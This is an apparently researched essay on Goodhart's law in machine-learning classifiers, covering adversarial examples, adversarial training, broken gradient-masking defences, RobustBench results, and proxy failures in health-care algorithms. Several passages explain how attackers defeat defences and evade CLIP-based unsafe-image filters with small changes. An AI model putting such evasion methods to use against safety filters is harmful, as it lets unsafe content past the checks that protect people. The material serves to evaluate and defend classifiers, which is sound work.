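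In Maxwell's example, one classifier is 99 percent accurate, another is 99.9 percent accurate, and their errors are independent. If there are two classes and 100,000 inputs, only the weaker classifier is wrong on 999 inputs, only the stronger one on 99, and both on 1. They disagree on 1,098 inputs, and the weaker one is wrong on 999 of these, or about 10 out of 11. Anyone with the stronger classifier can therefore find errors in the weaker one by looking for disagreements. Maxwell concluded that a full solution to adversarial examples would amount to perfect accuracy on every problem.

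The independence assumption matters less than it seems to. If the stronger classifier's 100 errors all fall among the weaker one's 1,000, they disagree on 900 inputs, and the weaker one is wrong every time. If no errors overlap, the weaker one is wrong in exactly 10 out of 11 disagreements. The source of the inputs matters much more. The two accuracies describe data like the test data, so the calculation holds for disagreements found in such data. Maxwell spoke of searching the input space, and a search can easily turn up static or oddly altered pictures, for which neither accuracy applies.

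Gurkenglas, a commenter, replied to Maxwell that the argument proves too much. A cat detector that mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats is worse than a perfect detector, but those close-ups aren't adversarial examples, because they are far from any likely starting image. Maxwell answered that any input counts if someone can deliberately use it to make the classifier err. People use the term both ways, so the definition can't settle much of the dispute. But Gurkenglas had identified a gap in the argument, since an error rate doesn't explain why there are errors right next to nearly every ordinary image. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that, for handwritten digits, a classifier could have a similar error rate with its errors much farther from ordinary images.

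One reply in favor of applying Goodhart's law is that selecting inputs with high scores also selects for errors that raise scores. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each input's score equals its quality, except that one input in 10,000, regardless of quality, gets 10 extra points. A test on a thousand examples would probably not reveal the error. The table shows the effect of accepting only inputs that score above a threshold.

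| Threshold | Share of accepted inputs with a false score | Average quality of accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.0 |

Raising the threshold on an unchanged score improves the selection at first, then makes it worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves results of this kind for a score M = G + error, where G is the goal. If the error is normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, and score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A related paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), notes that its own results assume no malicious party.

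Maxwell was therefore right that Goodhart's law applies even without an adversary. But the law predicts which errors people will encounter once they start selecting on the score, not just that errors exist. An attacker who can follow the gradient reaches the same errors without waiting for a one-in-10,000 input.

Maxwell also proposed a game to measure progress on Goodhart's law directly. A program receives inputs labelled with their values and must find the best input in a permitted region. It loses points if its choice falls short of the true maximum, but it can abstain and score zero. If the organisers inspect the program and then shrink the region to two inputs of their choosing, the game becomes the usual adversarial test. Maxwell argued that this test is artificial because people rarely face only two options, one of them designed to mislead. With more options, the program could return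 the best of its labelled examples. The argument is fair for programs that choose among inputs, but a spam filter has to classify every message it receives.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* defends the study of adversarial examples even where nobody expects an attacker. If engineers believe they have trained a network to recognise birds, but it has learned a strange set of images that includes many obvious non-birds, they don't understand what they have built.

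### Whether extrapolation counts

Some people would exclude extremal cases and apply Goodhart's law only when a proxy stops tracking its goal while at least one of them stays within its familiar range. Artificial sweetener, for example, breaks the link between sweetness and calories at ordinary levels of sweetness. By this standard, Goodhart's law covers padding an answer to a normal length but not a digit network's confidence when shown static, which comes from applying a learned rule too far from its training data.

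Slightly altered photographs are hard to place inside or outside the range of the training images. Every pixel keeps an ordinary value, and the score may be no higher than for a real photograph of the wrong class. But the combination of pixels has moved in directions in which the training images hardly vary. The classification therefore depends on how one measures the range, and there is no agreed way to do that for 150,528 pixel values.

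Manheim and Garrabrant's definition avoids this problem by classifying failures by their cause. When a university installs a spam filter trained on office mail, the new mail is unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to the filter's score. When someone searches for the image that a classifier scores highest, the search itself moves the input away from the training data. Only the second is a Goodhart effect, although the classifier is extrapolating in both. This distinction seems better because the two cases call for different precautions. The university needs examples of its own mail, while the person searching for images could also search less hard.

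### The most cat-like image

Adversarial examples show that a classifier's "cat" labels differ from a person's on some images, but finding those images may take an adversarial search. One experiment suggested by the dispute is to find the image that most strongly triggers the "cat" class and see whether it looks like a cat. If it does, people who optimise a learned score in good faith might get roughly what they want.

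*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes starting from random noise and adjusting an image to excite part of a network. In its plain form, this method usually produces an image full of nonsensical fine-grained patterns, which the article considers closely related to adversarial examples. Searching for longer tends to bring out some of what the network detects, but the patterns still dominate. They seem to come partly from network layers that skip or merge neighbouring pixels and so imprint a checkerboard on the gradient. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still reports such artefacts from naive searches.

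The result also depends on which number the search maximises. A network turns its raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a search can raise the probability of "cat" by making every other class less likely. According to *Feature Visualization*, this is often the easiest way. Maximising the raw score gave better-looking pictures.

Some adversarially trained networks do much better. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) obtained varied and realistic pictures by maximising such a network's class scores. Croce and colleagues found a similar contrast in CLIP. They started from a plain grey image and adjusted it until its representation matched that of a given photograph. The result was noise for standard CLIP but had the right content for an adversarially trained version.

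The result of the experiment depends as much on the search method as on the network. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) got natural-looking pictures from standard CLIP models without retraining them. They built each image as a sum of layers, with resolutions ranging from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture to 224 by 224 pixels. They adjusted all the layers at once while randomly shifting the image and adding noise. Adjusting the pixels directly produced the familiar noise-like images. The random shifts, added noise and use of several CLIP models together gave the pictures some structure, and the layers made them coherent.

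The search still found a shortcut, which was to put the words of the description in the image. CLIP gives such images a high score, so Fort and Whitaker penalised resemblance to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep writing out of the pictures.

Their explanation is that very many images match any given description, because CLIP reduces each image from 150,528 numbers to 512. Some of these images look natural and others look like noise, and how the search moves determines which kind it finds. They suggest that adversarial examples may be a symptom of optimisation that ignores the structure of natural images, rather than a fundamental limitation of such classifiers. This is good news for someone who controls the search, but it doesn't help someone who has to accept images from strangers. In Croce and colleagues' tests, a detector built on a standard CLIP model recognised 99.4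 percent of unsafe images, but only 4.2 percent after an attacker had altered them.

The experiment also provides little evidence about where the boundaries between classes lie. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) points out that classifiers learn to tell classes of objects from one another, and not necessarily from arbitrary images that contain no object. A classifier that confidently labels static as an object therefore clearly disagrees with people, but this is only indirect evidence that its boundary between cats and dogs is misplaced. The paper instead generates images on which two networks strongly disagree and asks people to classify them. It concludes that a network can resist small changes to images and still draw its boundaries in different places from people. Even if the image with the highest cat score were a perfect picture of a cat, the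 classifier could still make many errors on images with lower scores.

### A gap that opens in training

So far, the optimiser has been someone who chooses or alters inputs. Training is also optimisation, but it selects a classifier. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training opens a gap between intention and behaviour even if the objective is right. They call the common belief that a trained model satisfies its training objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They hold, for three reasons, that trained models practically never satisfy their objective.

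- Approximation error: the best rule that the network could represent is still worse than the best possible rule.
- Estimation error: the rule that best fits a finite set of examples is not the rule that best fits all the data the network will meet.
- Optimisation error: training stops before it finds even the rule that best fits the examples.

The three errors add up to the total shortfall from the best possible rule, which can't be negative. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three can be negative either, but the optimisation error can be, because their formula measures it on all the data. A network that stops short of fitting its training examples perfectly may do better on everything else. Stopping training early kept Nakkiran's black-and-white image classifier robust.

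Estimation error is the most important of the three because, unlike approximation and optimisation errors, it changes the objective. Finite data specify the objective on only part of the input space. Maier and colleagues treat this as a second misspecification, in addition to the difficulty of expressing human wishes mathematically. Their example is a network that learns to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them and fails when the background changes. Rule B is a clearer example because its correct labels left x2 entirely unspecified.

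They then apply the results on thick-tailed errors. As training optimises the proxy harder, further optimisation may remain useful, become useless or become harmful, depending on how large the discrepancy between proxy and goal can get compared with the goal. Nobody can measure that discrepancy without a mathematical statement of the goal, so nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins. They conclude from this, and from further premises about AI systems that act on their own, that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

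Parts of this argument are too strong for ordinary classifiers. Engineers can track the error on held-out examples and stop training when it starts to rise, so they can locate the turning point fairly well for data like the training data. Maier and colleagues are right that engineers can't locate it where they have no data.

A gap after training also doesn't prove that optimisation caused it. In the plane, gradient descent slowly turns a boundary like rule B's towards the true one, so the remaining tilt comes from too little training. On Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres, by contrast, optimising the proxy created errors in a network that had started with none.

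### How to classify a failure

To apply Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a reader can identify the goal and the proxy, then ask whether the failure would have been just as common if nobody had selected or changed anything for the sake of the proxy. If so, the cause is ordinary error or distribution shift. If pursuing the proxy made the failure more common, it is a Goodhart effect.

An altered image should be compared with an image given a random change of the same size, because any large enough change will cause errors. The early attacks on digit networks clearly qualify as cases of Goodhart's law, since even much larger random changes did less damage. Spam with innocent words pasted in also qualifies, because adding random dictionary words did not help spammers. The university's unfamiliar mail does not qualify. A close-up of the sun that a cat detector misclassifies qualifies only if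 someone found it by searching for high scores.

Training has a Goodhart effect when further optimisation makes the same classifier worse at the goal. The sphere network got worse, so its new errors are such an effect. Rule B's boundary was wrong before anyone attacked it, and more training would have improved it. Goodhart's law therefore explains how an attacker finds the point (0.98, −0.12), but the boundary runs there because x2 did not vary across the training examples.

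## Training classifiers to resist small changes, 2017 to 2026

Rule B makes errors close to the training examples because those examples never vary in x2. Adversarial training adds that variation. Each training step searches for changes to the examples, within the perturbation budget, that raise the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered copies with their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an early version in 2014, and most researchers now use the 2017 version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Adversarial training has become the main defence against small changes, partly because it remained effective against attacks that broke most other defences.

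### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that any permitted change can cause. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(fθ(x + δ), y)],

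where fθ is the network with weights θ, x is an image with label y, L is the loss and δ is any change within the budget. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in L-infinity, so no pixel value may move by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a deep network, so the procedure searches for it by repeating small versions of the fast gradient sign method. Researchers call this search projected gradient descent, or PGD. In Bartoldson and colleagues' recipe, one training step goes as follows:

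1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images and change each at random within the budget.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel value, and move every value two brightness steps in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring back any value that is now more than eight steps from the original.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

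With the search, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues also include the loss on the unaltered images to balance robust accuracy against ordinary accuracy.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.2 in the plane, the search moves the positive example (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.2). Rule B scores this point 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which is an error. Learning from it raises the weight on x1 and lowers the weight on x2, which ordinary training never changes. For any linear rule with weights w1 and w2, where w1 is positive, the worst score for this example is

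w1 − 0.2·(w1 + |w2|).

A large weight on x2 therefore raises the loss even though x2 is always zero in the data. The method assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences seemed to work only because the attacks used to test them failed. Suppose an engineer rounds rule B's score to 1 or −1. The boundary stays where it was, and the point (0.98, −0.12) still fools the classifier. But the rounded score is flat on either side of the boundary, so its gradient is zero. A gradient search starting at (1, 0) never moves, so the engineer measures a robust accuracy of 100 percent.

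If a defence rounds the classifier's score, an attacker can follow the gradient of the unrounded score instead. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the general technique, which replaces any part of a network that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation. If a defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Athalye and colleagues in 2018 defeated seven gradient-obscuring defences from a single conference.

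Testing then improved as researchers adopted adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Almost no papers proposing defences used such attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen of the newer defences, all from leading machine learning conferences, and found attacks that substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most gave no more protection than a baseline model. Twelve of the teams that had proposed the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

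One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to hide its gradients. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a small step. Other methods could still find the errors. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, lists a robust accuracy of 7.40 percent for such a network after attacks that included 30 runs of a search without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another version, which had also undergone adversarial training, to 0.16 percent.

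Other tests failed because researchers reused an attack adapted to a different defence, or maximised a quantity that was "not actually a good proxy for attack success". For example, if a defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, an attack that maximises only the classifier's error may produce images that the detector always rejects. The defence then looks strong however thorough the search is. Many researchers also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the result was often less robust than adversarial training alone because the attack they trained against was too weak to find the errors.

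These mistakes continued after 2020. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini examines a defence from a leading security conference. The network was 92 percent accurate, and the defenders' own attack raised its accuracy to 100 percent on a sample of images. Carlini reasoned that an attack that improves accuracy must be changing the images in the wrong direction. He changed one character of code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5 percent. Talluri describes how defences that use an image generator to clean each input before classifying it collapsed similarly in 2025. Earlier tests had calculated the gradient through the generator incorrectly and tried too few random draws.

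### AutoAttack and the upper bound

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make tests less dependent on how well each researcher tunes an attack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss
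- the same search aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that does not depend on the overall scale of the network's scores
- FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the boundary
- Square Attack, which changes randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

Talluri notes that when Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published defences, in all but one case robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

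AutoAttack's figure is an upper bound on true robustness, because an image may have an adversarial example that none of the four searches found. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and publishes the lowest figure as the "best known" robust accuracy. The table shows some of its entries for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known |
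|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

The Stable Neural ODE entry takes an existing robust network and adds a block that solves a differential equation. It lost 7 points when testers attacked it with images made to fool the original network.

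A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, which is its accuracy when inputs are changed slightly to fool it. RobustBench lists one small network with a robust accuracy of 32.64 percent under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 32.24 percent, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. However, its accuracy on unchanged inputs is only 44.73 percent.

### Why the leaderboard figures differ

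Sources disagree about which CIFAR-10 network is the most robust because they rank networks by different accuracy figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses AutoAttack results and puts MeanSparse first with 75.28 percent. RobustBench uses best known accuracy and puts the network from Bartoldson and colleagues first with 73.71 percent.

RobustBench's ranking is a better guide than AutoAttack scores for networks that use MeanSparse, an operation added after adversarial training. The leaderboard lists three such networks, two trained on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. All three score higher under AutoAttack than the same networks without MeanSparse, but lower under an attack that approximates the operation's gradient. Under that second attack, for example, adding MeanSparse to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues lowers robust accuracy from 73.71 to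 73.10 percent. The apparent improvement seems to come from making AutoAttack less effective.

The choice of test images also affects reported accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images to save computation, and its figures are about half a point above the leaderboard's. For Swin-L, a large ImageNet network, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports a robust accuracy of 62.3 percent on 1,000 images, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 59.6 percent on 5,000, a difference that chance alone could explain.

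ImageNet tests usually allow changes of only 4 brightness steps. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack that Bunzel found on RobustBench was 62.12 percent, which may be slightly too high because the network uses MeanSparse. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0 percent with a much larger network that is not in Bunzel's list. As of July 2026, the newest entry on RobustBench was from 2024.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

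A robust network cannot rely on faint patterns that predict the label but that small changes can reverse. Papers on robust networks seldom show how much accuracy is lost as a result, because they compare these networks with earlier robust ones. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs, in percentage points.

| Images and budget | All robust networks, against an ordinary network of the same or similar design | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary network |
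|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Comparing networks of the same design isolates the effect of adversarial training better than comparing with the best ordinary networks, which also use newer designs and sometimes far more data. But Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design for only 90 of the 186, and used a related design for 94 others. With exact matches alone, the loss is 7.9 points for the first row and 14.0 for CIFAR-100. All the ImageNet matches were exact.

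The network by Bartoldson and colleagues misclassifies about 6.3 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, more than twelve times the 0.5 percent that the best ordinary network misclassifies. Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one narrows this gap. One such combination on RobustBench has an accuracy of 95.23 percent on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 68.06 percent.

### More data, larger networks and synthetic images

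CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now add millions of synthetic ones from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large they get, and both B and E depend on image quality. With the poorest images, extra computing power was best spent mostly on a larger network. With good ones, it was best divided about equally between network size and data.

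The record network used 300 million synthetic images. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly from that network's level and level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited images as good as real ones. Matching human accuracy would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. That would take 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 an estimated 3,000 years.

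People might not do much better than 90 percent on this test. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the record network. The researchers estimated that about 10 percent of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one altered picture of a horse, but the only correct answer on the test is still "horse". The budget of 8 brightness steps is therefore too large for some of these tiny pictures, because it allows changes that cross the true boundary between classes.

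The two estimates of 90 percent may agree partly by chance. The first extrapolates a long way from networks that score below 75 percent, and the second comes from a few people and the images that fooled one network. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite evidence that images made to fool a robust network fool people more often than those made to fool an ordinary one, so the human limit could fall as networks improve.

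Wang and colleagues showed on ImageNet that more data can raise both ordinary and robust accuracy. They reduced computation by training mostly on shrunken images with one or two attack steps, then briefly on full-sized images with three. A mid-sized network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images reached 74.8 percent ordinary accuracy and 54.7 percent robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Training on a 13-million-image version for the same number of steps raised these to 75.8 and 56.1 percent. A larger network, trained for longer on more than a billion captioned images from the web, reached 83.3 and 68.2 percent.

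Increasing network size helped little without more data. On the original ImageNet, the larger network needed about three times the computation of the mid-sized one but gained only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. On the 13-million-image set, it gained 2.2 points. The biggest network, which reached 71.0 percent under AutoAttack, also resisted L2 changes better than earlier networks, although it was trained only against L-infinity changes.

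Larger models and models trained on more data also tend to be better at resisting changes that people can easily see. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models with coloured geometric masks, added objects, artistic renderings and other visible changes. The attacks' success rate averaged 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many weights. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on far more data. Six people who classified images under one of the most effective masks stayed above 93 percent accuracy at every level of opacity.

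### Where people put the boundary

Adversarial training keeps the learned boundary at least a certain distance from the training examples but doesn't otherwise determine where the boundary goes. For example, suppose a rule takes the sign of x1 + 3·x2. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, its worst score at (1, 0) is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, so its robust accuracy on the original data is 100 percent. Yet it misclassifies (1, −0.5), with a score of −0.5, because its boundary tilts far from the vertical.

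Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested whether robust image classifiers have the same problem. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and, for each of the six pairs, generated images that the two networks would assign to different classes, chosen from eight familiar ones such as lion, golden retriever and race car. The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels, to keep the images object-like. It used no gradients, so hidden gradients could not have affected it. The researchers kept the three strongest disagreements for each pair of networks and each combination of classes, 1,008 images in all.

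Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 168 images each, giving ten judgements per image. Each network matched an individual's choice 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time on the images designed for it. The majority of the other people who saw the same image matched that choice 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. On images where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice 45.3 to 54.5 percent of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched them 48.0 to 52.6 percent of the time.

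The design of the experiment partly explains these figures. The two networks in each comparison always gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of them, so the average over the four networks had to be 50 percent. A single network could still have scored much higher. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one network's predictions, and that network scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent. The networks' actual scores, all near 50 percent, therefore show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. When the researchers also took confidence into account, two of the networks showed a weak correspondence with people.

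The stronger evidence comes from seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench, which the images were not made to target. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The best of the seventeen reached 73.2 percent. Agreement with people did not clearly rise with robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy or size, though seventeen networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The images came from disagreements among similar networks, so these figures do not describe performance on everyday photographs.

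Reznik and colleagues do not consider this a failure of adversarial training on its own terms, since the networks still resist small changes to real photographs. The generated images lie outside the regions the training constrains. The researchers suggest trying classifiers that learn what images of each class look like, as well as how to tell classes apart. Such classifiers matched people better on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody has compared them with people on generated images like these at ImageNet's scale.

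### Whether the test resembles real attacks

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies should not adopt robust classifiers. Suppose that a fraction p of inputs are attacks, that every attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds, and that all errors are equally harmful. If the ordinary classifier has accuracy A, a robust one is worthwhile only if its accuracy is above A × (1 − p). If A is 95 percent and p is 1 percent, the robust classifier must be more than 94.05 percent accurate.

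That calculation assumes that the robust classifier is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs, which current ones are not. The record CIFAR-10 network is 93.68 percent accurate on ordinary inputs and 73.71 percent accurate on attacks. Compared with an ordinary network that is 96 percent accurate, it makes fewer errors overall only if attacks exceed about 3 percent of inputs. But if a successful attack is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary error, the break-even point falls to about 3 inputs in 10,000. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can be this unequal, as when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts.

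They also estimate that training a robust network takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. This seems too high for current methods, since the ten-step search increases computation about ninefold, though a robust network may also need to be larger and train on more data. They advise looking first for cheaper protection in the surrounding system and considering whether anyone has a reason to attack.

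Real attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small. A spammer, for example, can rewrite the whole message. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most effective attack, the models did worse than random guessing. A high score against changes up to one fixed size is therefore weak evidence of security.

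In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend the small-change test on the grounds that passing it is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness. An unrestricted attacker can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails this test is not robust to unrestricted attacks either. Limiting the size of the changes also lets researchers compare defences on equal terms. Rando and colleagues call resisting small changes a "toy" problem and point out that it remains largely unsolved.

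Carlini values the attacker as a way to estimate a classifier's worst case, while conceding that nobody will profit from making a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. If someone trying to cause an error can't, chance won't cause it either. This holds only for the changes the attacker was allowed to make. For example, no allowed change makes the rule x1 + 3·x2 fail, but the rule is still wrong at (1, −0.5).

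Raff and colleagues' argument is about what a company should buy. It is convincing where attacks are rare and cheap to undo, but it doesn't show that the test is irrelevant to security. The filter that helped remove unsafe pictures from LAION-5B missed most pornographic test images after small changes. Someone trying to get such pictures past a filter has a reason to keep the changes small, because viewers still have to see the original picture.

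## Classifiers that fail on new data without an attacker, 2018 to 2026

Nobody deliberately searches for errors in most classifiers, yet many do badly on ordinary data. The training labels may be a poor proxy for the intended judgement, or the data a classifier is used on may differ from its training data, and some classifiers have both problems.

### Health-care costs in place of medical need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital.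 Outsiders rarely learn how these products work, but the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the label it predicts.

The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. At this hospital, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th for it. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

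The algorithm was fair when judged by the costs it was trained to predict. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons for this gap, including transport, work, childcare and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, in which those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. A more accurate prediction of costs would not have helped, whatever the mix of causes. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable and well-measured quantity.

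To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained three new algorithms that differed only in the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each score. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

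| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on its own label but reasonably well on the other two, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which label to use. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

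The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the inputs and training process unchanged. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. Poor access to care can therefore hide illness as well as reduce spending. If it did, the true gap was larger than the measured one. Cost had diverged from need before anyone trained an algorithm on it, and no patient or hospital had changed its spending to obtain a better score, so this was not causal Goodhart.

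### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a classifier that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. The first version was linear, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a score by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

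Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis classifier on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. That review pooled three outside studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, so the 2021 result was not an exception. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which tested the model in two emergency departments, cites earlier research on admitted patients in which alerts at the usual thresholds caught 33 percent of sepsis cases and were correct 12 percent of the time.

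The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 comes partly from the move to new hospitals and partly from a change in labels. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, and the 2021 study used a clinical definition. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were imprecise and did not capture what matters to patients. The published figures don't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the new hospitals.

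The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a high score may only reflect that suspicion. Such an input improves the AUROC in past records but does little to help the doctor who receives the alert.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each adjusted it beforehand. For each system, they found the threshold that would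 catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
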